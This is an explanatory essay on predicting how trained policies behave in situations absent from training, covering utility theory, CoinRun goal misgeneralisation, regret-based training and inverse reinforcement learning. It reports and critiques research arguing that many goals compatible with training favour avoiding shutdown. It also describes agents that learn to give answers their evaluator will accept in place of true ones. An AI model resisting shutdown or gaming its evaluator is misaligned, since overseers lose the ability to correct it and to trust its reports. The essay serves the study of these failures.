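# Representing what a trained policy prefers in situations absent from its training

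## Policies, preferences and situations outside training

A policy is the rule a trained system uses to turn observations into actions. In current machine learning, this rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train the system by running it through many situations and adjusting the parameters so that its behaviour scores better. The situations it encounters during training, and how often it encounters each, make up its training distribution. Once in use, the system sooner or later encounters a situation that was absent from training, and people would like to know beforehand what it will do.

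One approach is to describe the policy by its preferences. An observer infers these from the policy's choices and uses them to predict choices it has not yet faced. Economists and psychologists have described people this way for about a century, and most of the formal tools come from their work. These tools summarise observed choices well, but they are not enough on their own to predict choices among unfamiliar options.

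### How reward shapes a policy

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines it as a function from all the inputs a system receives to probabilities over its decisions. This definition fits both a game-playing agent that maps screen images to button presses and a language model. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the model itself is the policy (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025).

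In reinforcement learning the score takes the form of a reward, a number that arrives after each action. The sum of rewards from some point onward, usually with later ones counting for less, is the return. One of the earliest training methods, REINFORCE, lets the policy act for an episode and then changes the parameters θ as follows, in the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024):

θ ← θ + η Σₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ) γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ

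Here Gₖ is the return from step k onward, γ is the discount on later steps, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ) makes the action just taken more probable. A large positive return moves them far in that direction, and a negative return moves them in the opposite direction. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the result behind this update underlies almost all later policy optimisation methods.

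Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier on adjustments. The update does not require the trained network to represent the reward or aim at it. The sum also covers only states that the system visited during training. As a side effect, the adjustments made for those states also change the policy's behaviour in states it never reached, because the same parameters produce its output in every state.

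### Ways to be absent from training

Researchers call a situation out-of-distribution when it never or almost never occurred in training. The term covers very different kinds of change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides a single step of interaction into five components, any of which can change: the states in which episodes start, how states produce observations, the mechanism that carries out the policy's actions, the dynamics (how the world responds), and the reward. In a driving example from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a new city changes the starting states, bad weather changes the observations, a different road surface changes the dynamics, and a new destination changes the reward.

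Wibowo and colleagues found, in published benchmarks and in their own small grid-world experiments, that the ranking of training methods depended on which component shifted, and that no method was best under all of the changes. A policy's ability to cope with fog is therefore no particular reason to trust it on ice.

How far a situation lies from training also matters. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of familiar design, seen from a familiar angle, is barely outside training. If training covered forks with three tines and with five, a four-tined fork lies between familiar examples but not very close to any of them. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is far outside training. The survey of zero-shot generalisation uses a separate term, combinatorial interpolation, for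 cases where every ingredient is familiar and only the combination is new, as when training included red objects and cups but never a red cup. New kinds of task are farthest from training, as when a system trained only on conversation is given wide authority.

Good performance in familiar conditions does little to show which policies will work in new ones. *ThinkWorld* (2026) tested robot policies on hanging cups, matching colours and sorting objects, first under familiar conditions and then with new colours, objects, environments or required movements. The methods performed about equally well under familiar conditions. Under the new conditions the differences widened, and the comparison methods' success rates fell substantially. Each setting had only five trials, so the exact rates are unreliable, but a drop after near-equal performance is what makes it hard to predict how policies will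 behave in new conditions.

### A fact without a short description

A neural network defines an output for every input in the right format. If a robot's policy receives a picture of a room that nobody has ever built, it still returns action probabilities. What a trained policy would do in a situation it has never met is therefore already determined, up to the randomness in sampling its actions. In the words of the essay on broadening training sets, the network is "always generalizing exactly correctly according to its own internal standards". People who say it generalises badly are comparing its behaviour with what they hoped it would do.

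Running the policy and observing what it does is often the right way to learn how it behaves in a new situation. But there are far too many possible situations to try, and some cannot be simulated faithfully, some are dangerous to stage, and some are ones nobody has thought of. The policy's parameters describe it completely, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about what the policy will do on a given input without running it. People lack a description that is short enough to reason with and available before the situation arises.

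There is no general method for producing a policy that works in unfamiliar environments. According to the survey, it is easy to construct families of environments in which experience with some members doesn't help at all with the others. Any guarantee has to rest on an assumption about what the familiar and unfamiliar environments have in common.

### When behaviour counts as a preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as an agent's comparative evaluation, as in "A prefers X to Y". In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Most philosophers reject this definition for people because they take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. For a trained network, the behavioural definition is more cautious because it makes no claim about feelings. A preference is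 then a stable tendency to choose one option over another when both are available.

Calling a system's behaviour a preference helps to predict what it will do only if the behaviour is competent and consistent. To be competent, the system must be able to reach either option, so that its failure to take one reflects more than inability. A robot that jams against the left-hand wall has not shown a preference for the wall in this sense. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) includes the same condition in its definition of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system performs capably in new situations while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. A robot that takes the red cup only when that cup is on the left does not consistently prefer red, and an observer who swaps the cups will find a preference for the left. With language models,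 an observer can also ask for a choice instead of watching one. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) works mainly with such stated preferences, which need not match the preferences that a system's actions reveal.

Decision theory defines consistency across many choices by two conditions. Completeness requires that for any options A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. An agent with cyclic preferences can lose money without limit. For example, a stamp collector who will pay ten cents for each swap in a cycle of three stamps spends thirty cents to get back the first stamp.

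A utility function can represent preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. The function assigns each option a number, so that A's number is at least as high as B's exactly when A is at least as good as B. For a hundred options, a hundred numbers encode the preferences between all 4,950 pairs. Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1.

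John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how lotteries can give the distances between utilities meaning as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holiday destinations. Suppose someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem adds two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that whenever B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect, with the same probability, into two options never reverses the preference between them. Preferences over lotteries meet all four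 conditions if and only if some utility function represents them as maximising expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

This extends a description to new cases, since a few fixed utilities determine the choice between any two lotteries over the same outcomes, including lotteries that nobody has offered. The extension depends on the independence condition, which people often violate. Many would take $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 66% chance of $2,400, a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities produces both choices. Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem doesn't cover outcomes that were missing from the original set.

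Real policies also vary from one trial to the next. The usual remedy is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which better options are more likely but not certain:

P(A over B) = σ(v(A) − v(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic function, and v is the value of an option. Options of equal value each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If the values differ by 1, the better option has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Many versions multiply the difference by a parameter β. Choice is random when β is zero and approaches always choosing the better option as β grows. The log-odds of one option over another are the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and in this model the log-odds of A over C equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. Brown and Young treat this additivity as a probabilistic counterpart of transitivity. It makes the model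 testable, because an observer can fit values to some of the pairs and check whether they predict the rest.

### From summary to prediction

A household robot that is offered two cups at a time might fetch A over B in 88% of trials, B over C in 73%, and A over C in 95%. In a logistic choice model, values of 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C fit these choices almost perfectly. If somebody then buys a fourth cup, D, the earlier choices don't determine its value.

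The fitted values do not constrain v(D). Any number is compatible with everything the robot has done so far and gives complete, transitive preferences over the four cups. The axioms of rational choice do not narrow the range, because they require only that some coherent extension exist, and every position for D is coherent. Correctly predicting held-out choices among A, B and C does not help either, since it confirms the fitted values for those cups but provides no evidence about D.

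To get a prediction, the observer has to tie D to the others. Suppose that A is large and red and has a handle, B is small and red without one, C is small and blue without one, and D is large and blue without one. Here are two ways to build the values out of features:

| Cup | Value if size counts 2 and red counts 1 | Value if a handle counts 2 and red counts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: large, red, handle | 3 | 3 |
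| B: small, red, no handle | 1 | 1 |
| C: small, blue, no handle | 0 | 0 |
| D: large, blue, no handle | 2 | 0 |

The two accounts make the same predictions for every choice the robot has made, but they differ on D against B. The robot would take D about 73% of the time if size counts and about 27% of the time if the handle counts. More trials with the old cups couldn't show which account is right, because size and handle always went together. The same ambiguity arose for an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin and the end of the level went together during training.

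In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question the notion of preference itself. They argue that a preference only orders two options, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty or health. Without those reasons, they argue, a model of someone's preferences is unlikely to extend to new options in ways the person would endorse. They also note that a list of comparisons alone gives little or no guidance in novel choices, and that an unconstrained utility function can fit any behaviour by assigning a high value to exactly what happened. They are criticising the use of preferences to represent human values, and a cup-fetching robot may have no reasons in their sense. But a narrower form of the objection applies to the robot, because its ranking of A, B and C does not include whatever produced that ranking,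 and the prediction about D depends on what did.

The most familiar way to fill the gap is to use shared features, and this has worked for predicting people's choices. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast ridership on BART, a rail system then being built around San Francisco. Nobody had ridden it yet, so there were no choices to fit. McFadden's team used a many-option version of the Boltzmann formula, built each travel mode's value from attributes such as cost and waiting time, and estimated the weight of each attribute from trips people were already making. As McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine (2002), the model predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. The rest of the forecast was less accurate. The model predicted 14.9% for buses and 55.8% for driving alone, and the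 actual shares were 12.2% and 59.9%. McFadden conceded in the same article that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station. A forecast can be accurate because its errors happen to cancel, and in a different city they might not have.

Another kind of assumption concerns causes. Suppose a system acts as though it maximises some utility under a world model, which represents how the world responds to actions. An observer who knew both the utility and the world model could work out what the system would choose under changed dynamics. But Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour in one setting may fit several world models that imply different actions in the next. A third approach is to find a quantity inside the network that tracks what it chooses, then measure that quantity for the new option. This requires no list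 of features drawn up in advance. It assumes that the quantity still governs choice when the options are unfamiliar, which the choices used to find it cannot establish.

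## The CoinRun agent and goals that training cannot tell apart

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the only reward is for collecting the coin. A program generates as many levels as developers want, so an agent has to learn to run and jump in general instead of memorising a route.

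In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always in the same place. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then ran it in levels where the coin was at a random but reachable position. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when it happened to run into it.

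Koch and colleagues use only a chart to show how often this happened. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give exact figures for an agent they trained in the same way but scored differently. Over 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, it collected the coin in 59.13%, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline program that had learned nothing and picked at random among three rightward moves. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and added a check by making the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, though an agent that was looking for the coin should have done worse.

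### Going right or going to the wall

Every level ended in a wall, so "reach the end of the level", "go to the wall" and "keep moving right" all described the agent's behavior equally well. Koch and colleagues separated the last two by letting the character pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through.

Another part of the same network suggested a different goal. Actor-critic training gives the network two outputs, an actor that picks the action and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates guide training, but the agent does not use them to choose actions. In the runs with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. Someone who took the critic's output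 for the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall or come back to it.

Looking inside the network on ordinary levels would also have misled an observer. Earlier interpretability work had found that the critic seemed to assign value to the coin. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), applied the same tools to levels with moved coins and found that the critic generally no longer assigned the coin any positive value.

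### How many moved coins it takes

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent later ran past it. Accounts of the 2% result differ. A reader commenting on the post by jbkjr and Langosco took the chart to show that misses fell to about a third, while *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), describes 2% as enough to prevent the failure. On both accounts, moving the coin in a few levels had a large effect. Moving it a short distance was also enough in *Goal Misgeneralization*, where agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere.

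CoinRun may be an easy case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute required different behavior. In one maze, the cheese usually lay in the top-left corner, so the agent could learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. In another, the agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys, and it could learn to collect keys for their own sake. In both, standard training produced the wrong goal until the share of these levels reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

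They also prove that training may not distinguish the two goals even when a few levels separate them. Scale the return so that it lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels that separate the goals. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops at a policy within some margin ε of the best, so it can stop at this one if α is no larger than ε. For example, with a margin of 2%, training cannot rule out an agent that pursues the wrong goal if only 1% of levels separate the two. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to find such a policy.

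### Telling a wrong goal from no goal

Koch and colleagues first called this an objective robustness failure. In a later version of the paper they called it goal misgeneralisation, a term that applies only if the agent remains competent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the CoinRun agent received reward if and only if it collected the coin, which is exactly what its developers wanted, so the failure does not come from a badly written reward.

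Some utility function fits any behaviour, so researchers need a test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. The later version borrows one from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that an observer has recorded. One explanation is that a goal-pursuing agent produced it. The other is a device, a fixed table that turns the current observation into an action without regard to any goal. Since the observer does not know which agent or which device, the test averages over all of them:

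p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) p(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η(d) p(τ | d)

R ranges over possible reward functions and d over possible devices, and η gives each candidate its prior weight. Agents and devices both sometimes act at random, so an occasional odd move does not rule out a candidate. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability that an agent produced the trajectory is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

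Koch and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, using trajectories they constructed to represent different outcomes. In the middle columns, a lower number means a more probable trajectory.

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal at its training location | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old location after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
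| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates incompetence from a wrong goal, at least for trajectories made to illustrate the difference. It cannot identify the goal from training behaviour. The candidate reward functions included "go to this particular square" and "go to the marked goal", and as long as the marked goal stays on that square, any given trajectory is equally probable under both. Koch and colleagues also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. They did not apply the test to the CoinRun agent.

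### The goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, divide the possible states into S_train, those the agent visited in training, and S_ood, those it did not. They call the goals that training leaves open the training-compatible goal set. This set contains every reward function under which the trained agent takes the best available action in each state of S_train.

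For CoinRun, two members are easy to write down:

r_coin(s) = 1 if the character is touching the coin in state s, and 0 otherwise

r_end(s) = 1 if the character is at the right end of the level in state s, and 0 otherwise

In every training state the coin is at the right end, so the two functions agree there and lead to the same actions. They differ only where the coin has moved. Krakovna and Kramar mention these two types, but their definition allows many more. For example, a function could equal r_coin on ordinary levels and reward standing at the left-hand edge whenever the coin is somewhere else. This would be an absurd description of the agent, but it fits the training just as well because the coin is never somewhere else during training.

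The set can be large even when goals are much simpler than that. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that reproduce her past choices. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns from two bookings, and in both she took the only non-stop flight on offer. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 also reproduce both bookings, because the weight on stops is enough to rank the non-stop flight first, but they favour expensive night flights. On a new list of flights, an assistant with those weights books the one Alice would like least.

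### From unknown goals to a prediction about shutdown

Although this set of goals is very permissive, Krakovna and Kramar use counting to derive a prediction from it about new situations. They build on *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which showed that many decision procedures favour keeping options open if changing their goals can easily redirect them.

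Suppose the agent reaches a new state where one action shuts it down for good and the others let it continue. Rewards are never negative. The agent can collect the shutdown state's reward only once, but other states are recurrent, so it can keep returning to them and collect their reward each time. With a discount factor γ close to 1, later visits still count for a lot.

Suppose a reward function in the set makes shutdown the best choice. It gives a reward of 10 for shutdown and 1 for each visit to a recurrent state, and continuing is worth five visits after discounting. Shutdown then returns 10 and continuing returns 5. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown returns 1 and continuing returns 50. Both states lie outside training, so the swapped function still fits the training data and also belongs to the set.

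If n recurrent states are available for such a swap, each reward function that favours shutdown has n distinct partners that favour continuing. At least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in the set therefore favour continuing. With nine such states, this bound is 90%, and it rises as γ approaches 1 and more states qualify.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions that the agent has learned a goal and that this goal is a uniform random draw from the training-compatible set. They also assume finitely many states and actions, non-negative rewards, a high discount factor, and that no training state can be reached from the new one. The argument seems to need one more condition, which they do not list. A swap leaves the training actions optimal only if no untried action in training would have led to the states involved. CoinRun meets this condition because the coin does not move during play,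 so no action in an ordinary level leads to a level with a moved coin. If the agent could have reached the shutdown state during training but never did, changing that state's reward might make the untried action optimal, and the new reward function would no longer be compatible with training.

Assuming a uniform draw turns a count of reward functions into a probability about an agent, but CoinRun is evidence against that assumption. If every arrangement of rewards over the unvisited states were equally likely, an agent's goal in a level with a moved coin would be unrelated to its behaviour in training, and it would head for some arbitrary spot. The agents trained by Koch and colleagues, by Armstrong and colleagues and in *Goal Misgeneralization* all ran to the right instead. So n/(n + 1) describes the set of reward functions, and it could be well above or well below the chance that a real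 agent avoids shutdown.

### Lemma 1 and the evaluator

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make weaker assumptions and draw a weaker conclusion. They assign no probabilities to goals. They consider a training environment under a set S of available conditions, each a distribution over what can happen, and compare two utility functions: U, which the developers train on, and an alternative Ũ.

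- The environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if, under every condition in S, the two have exactly the same optimal policies.
- Ũ substantially diverges from U if there is some condition under which every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.

In CoinRun, let U reward getting the coin and Ũ reward reaching the right end of the level. On ordinary levels, the same policies are best for both. If the coin is well off the direct route, every policy that is best for reaching the end misses the coin.

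Their Lemma 1 concerns any training strategy that may output any agent that is optimal for U throughout S. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such a strategy may output an agent that goal misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ under all conditions, inside and outside S. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U throughout S, so training may output it. But Ũ diverges substantially from U, so there is a condition outside S where the agent competently pursues Ũ and does very badly by U.

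Friedl and colleagues use the lemma to study honesty. Suppose an agent labels code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer grades the labels. The agent could learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer will think. If the engineer never makes a mistake on the training examples, no amount of feedback can distinguish the two. The predictions differ on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. A training strategy that is indifferent between capable agents may therefore produce what they call an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer its evaluator would accept, even though all the training feedback was correct.

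The conclusion is stronger when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, meaning that the agent's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. In the single-decision settings that the theorem covers, every agent that is optimal on the training objective is then an evaluation simulator, because the agent scores by matching the verdict. Mistakes that the agent cannot predict need not have this effect.

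### Is training indifferent?

Lemma 1 follows almost directly from its definitions, so its significance depends on the premise that training may output any of the capable agents. As a description of how training works, that premise is false, because training methods and network designs have inductive biases, which are tendencies to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Koch and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal has an advantage when it is simpler than the intended one, supplies reward more often, or is easier for the network to predict. They suspect that the CoinRun agent learned to go right because "move right" is such a simple rule for choosing actions. Brown and Young have since measured such tendencies in maze agents.

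But Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. A bias that nobody has measured does not help developers exclude the bad agent, so the premise can hold for them even when the training process strongly favours one outcome. The premise fails once developers have good evidence about which goals their method favours. In CoinRun the bias favoured the wrong goal, and an observer who knew about it would have predicted the failure more confidently than the lemma justifies.

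Goal misgeneralisation can also occur when the training levels distinguish the two goals. When 1% of the levels in the corner maze had the cheese elsewhere, the two goals no longer had the same optimal policies, and Lemma 1 no longer applied. Standard training still produced agents that went to the corner. To prevent this, evidence against the wrong goal has to be frequent enough for training to respond to it.

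### Training against the ambiguity

Abdel Sadek and colleagues try to make that evidence more frequent without knowing in advance what the wrong goal is. Their method uses regret, the gap between what the agent earned on a level and the most it could have earned. A second program, the adversary, keeps selecting high-regret levels for further training. An agent that ignores the cheese has the highest regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of them. In the corner maze, agents trained with each of the regret-based methods they tested learned the right goal when only 1% of the underlying levels distinguished the goals.

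An agent that came close enough to minimising its worst-case regret would provably avoid the problem anywhere in the space of levels, but current methods do not always get that close. When levels that distinguish the goals were extremely rare, the adversary had too few of them unless it could create more by editing other levels. In the maze with keys and chests, one version of the method did worse than standard training because it estimated regret poorly. The approach also assumes that developers can run the levels that distinguish the goals and that the reward is correct in them.

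Armstrong and colleagues tried a harder task, in which the agent receives no reward information in levels with moved coins. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, first learned from ordinary levels which situations brought reward. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, heading mainly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps. It compared these with the training images and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin.

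A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two hypothesised rewards. Alternatively, a person could look at an image typical of each and pick the right reward, which took a single bit of feedback. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of the chosen reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it collected the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
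| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The last agent seemed to pursue the coin. In a level where the standard agent left the coin behind and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. It is hard to say how many of those misses come from poor play, because Armstrong and colleagues give no figure for an agent trained with the true reward on moved coins. It is also hard to judge how well the method would work elsewhere. The training-compatible set for CoinRun is enormous, and one bit of human feedback was enough only because ACE had already reduced the set to two candidates, one of them correct. ACE needed images from the new levels to do this, and developers can collect such images only if they can reach the new situation before it matters.

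## Recovering a reward function from a policy and moving it to a new environment

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that a given policy seems to maximise, which is the reverse of learning a policy from a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for doing this when the observed behaviour is optimal. They also characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, so researchers knew from the start that more than one reward function can fit the same policy.

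People expected a reward function to carry over to new environments better than a policy would. If an observer copies a driver's habit of turning left at a bridge, the habit is useless once the bridge closes. A reward function that penalises travel time and collisions still ranks the remaining routes, and a planning algorithm can use it to find the best one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If that were right, an observer could forecast what a policy will do in a new environment by recovering a reward function from its behaviour in training and working out which actions maximise that reward in the new environment.

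### What the observer has to assume

The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and some probability of starting in each state. A transition function τ, called the "dynamics" below, gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition, and γ is again the discount on later rewards. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking it in state s and acting optimally from then on.

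The observer also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's reward determines its policy. The simplest is that the agent always acts optimally. Another is Boltzmann-rational choice, with Q(s, a) as the value of each option. A third, maximal causal entropy, adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, so the agent spreads its choices over several actions.

Even with a correct behavioural model and unlimited data, several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, so researchers call the reward partially identifiable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describe exactly which reward functions these are.

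### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same

One such change is potential shaping. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and produces a new reward:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. Discounted by that step, the loss is also γΦ(s′), so the added terms cancel along any path except for −Φ(s₀) at the starting state s₀. This term changes the value of every course of action from s₀ by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choices don't change either, because its log-odds depend only on the difference in value between two actions in the same state.

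Another is redistribution over successor states, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. It raises the reward for some outcomes of an action and lowers it for others, keeping the action's expected reward the same:

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)], with S′ drawn from τ(s, a)

It can also change the reward of an impossible transition by any amount, since that transition has no weight in the average.

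Different kinds of data leave different amounts of ambiguity. The table assumes unlimited data of each kind and correct behavioural models. A fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory, and "noisy" means the choices follow the Boltzmann formula.

| Data | What can still vary in the reward |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or maximal-causal-entropy policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Trajectories sampled from either policy | The same, plus any reward on transitions the agent cannot reach |
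| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal Φ in all starting states, and rewards on unreachable transitions |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, plus the scale of the reward |

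Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones, which give only the order of two fragments. When choices are noisy, how often someone picks the worse fragment indicates how far apart the fragments are in value. Comparing fragments also avoids the problem with redistribution, because it can set one outcome of an action directly against another. A policy shows only how the agent ranks actions, each of which may lead to several outcomes.

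This ambiguity doesn't matter if the observer uses the recovered reward only in the environment where they inferred it. For Boltzmann-rational choice and maximal causal entropy, which both involve randomness, Skalse and Abate show that all compatible rewards rank policies in the same order in that environment. For optimal behaviour, all compatible rewards have the same best policies there but may rank the other policies differently.

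### When the dynamics change

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Action a leads to state s1 or s2 with a probability of 0.5 each, and action b gives a certain reward of 0.6. The agent prefers b. Any pair of rewards for s1 and s2 that averages 0.5 explains this preference equally well. Now suppose the probability that a leads to s1 rises to 0.9 and the agent knows it.

| Reward on s1 and s2 | Value of a in training | Value of a afterwards | Predicted choice |
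|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | a |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | b |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | b |

Watching the agent for longer in the original environment would not help identify its reward. If it is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, it picks b in about 73% of training trials under all three rewards. After the change, the predicted chance of picking a is about 95%, 27% or less than 1%, depending on the reward.

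The CoinRun agent's training did not determine its goal in states it had never visited. An observer recovering a reward function from a policy may know the policy perfectly in every state, but the ambiguity about the reward function appears when a familiar action has different consequences in a new environment.

Lemma 114 in Skalse and Abate's paper generalises the example to any true reward R₁, any training dynamics τ₁ and any new dynamics τ₂. We can choose any number r(s, a) for each state s and action a where the two dynamics differ. There is always a reward R₂ that gives every action the same expected reward as R₁ under τ₁, and gives those state-action pairs expected reward r(s, a) under τ₂.

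The proof needs two equations for each affected action. In the example, with x for the reward on s1 and y for the reward on s2, they are:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.9x + 0.1y = r

Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. Setting x = 12.375 and y = −11.375 makes *a* worth 10 after the change and keeps the average under the old probabilities at 0.5.

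Skalse and Abate also prove that even a slight difference in dynamics, for a single action in a single state, is enough to remove any guarantee. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, tied to the worst loss from maximising one reward when the other is correct. Under the new dynamics, the distance between compatible rewards can be arbitrarily close to 1.

When the change is small, this worst case requires extreme rewards. If the probability of s1 rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, making a worth 0.7 takes rewards of 10.5 and −9.5. An observer who knew that both rewards lay between 0 and 1 could conclude that a is now worth between 0.49 and 0.51, and that the agent still prefers b. If the probability rises to 0.9, the same limits allow a to be worth anything from 0.1 to 0.9, so the observer can no longer predict which action the agent prefers. A limit on rewards can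 therefore justify transfer across small changes, but the observer has to learn that limit from a source other than the policy.

Larger changes to the environment can reverse the forecast even without extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which an agent that tries to step right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they reward trying to step right equally. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent that tries to step right always moves straight, which the second function penalises.

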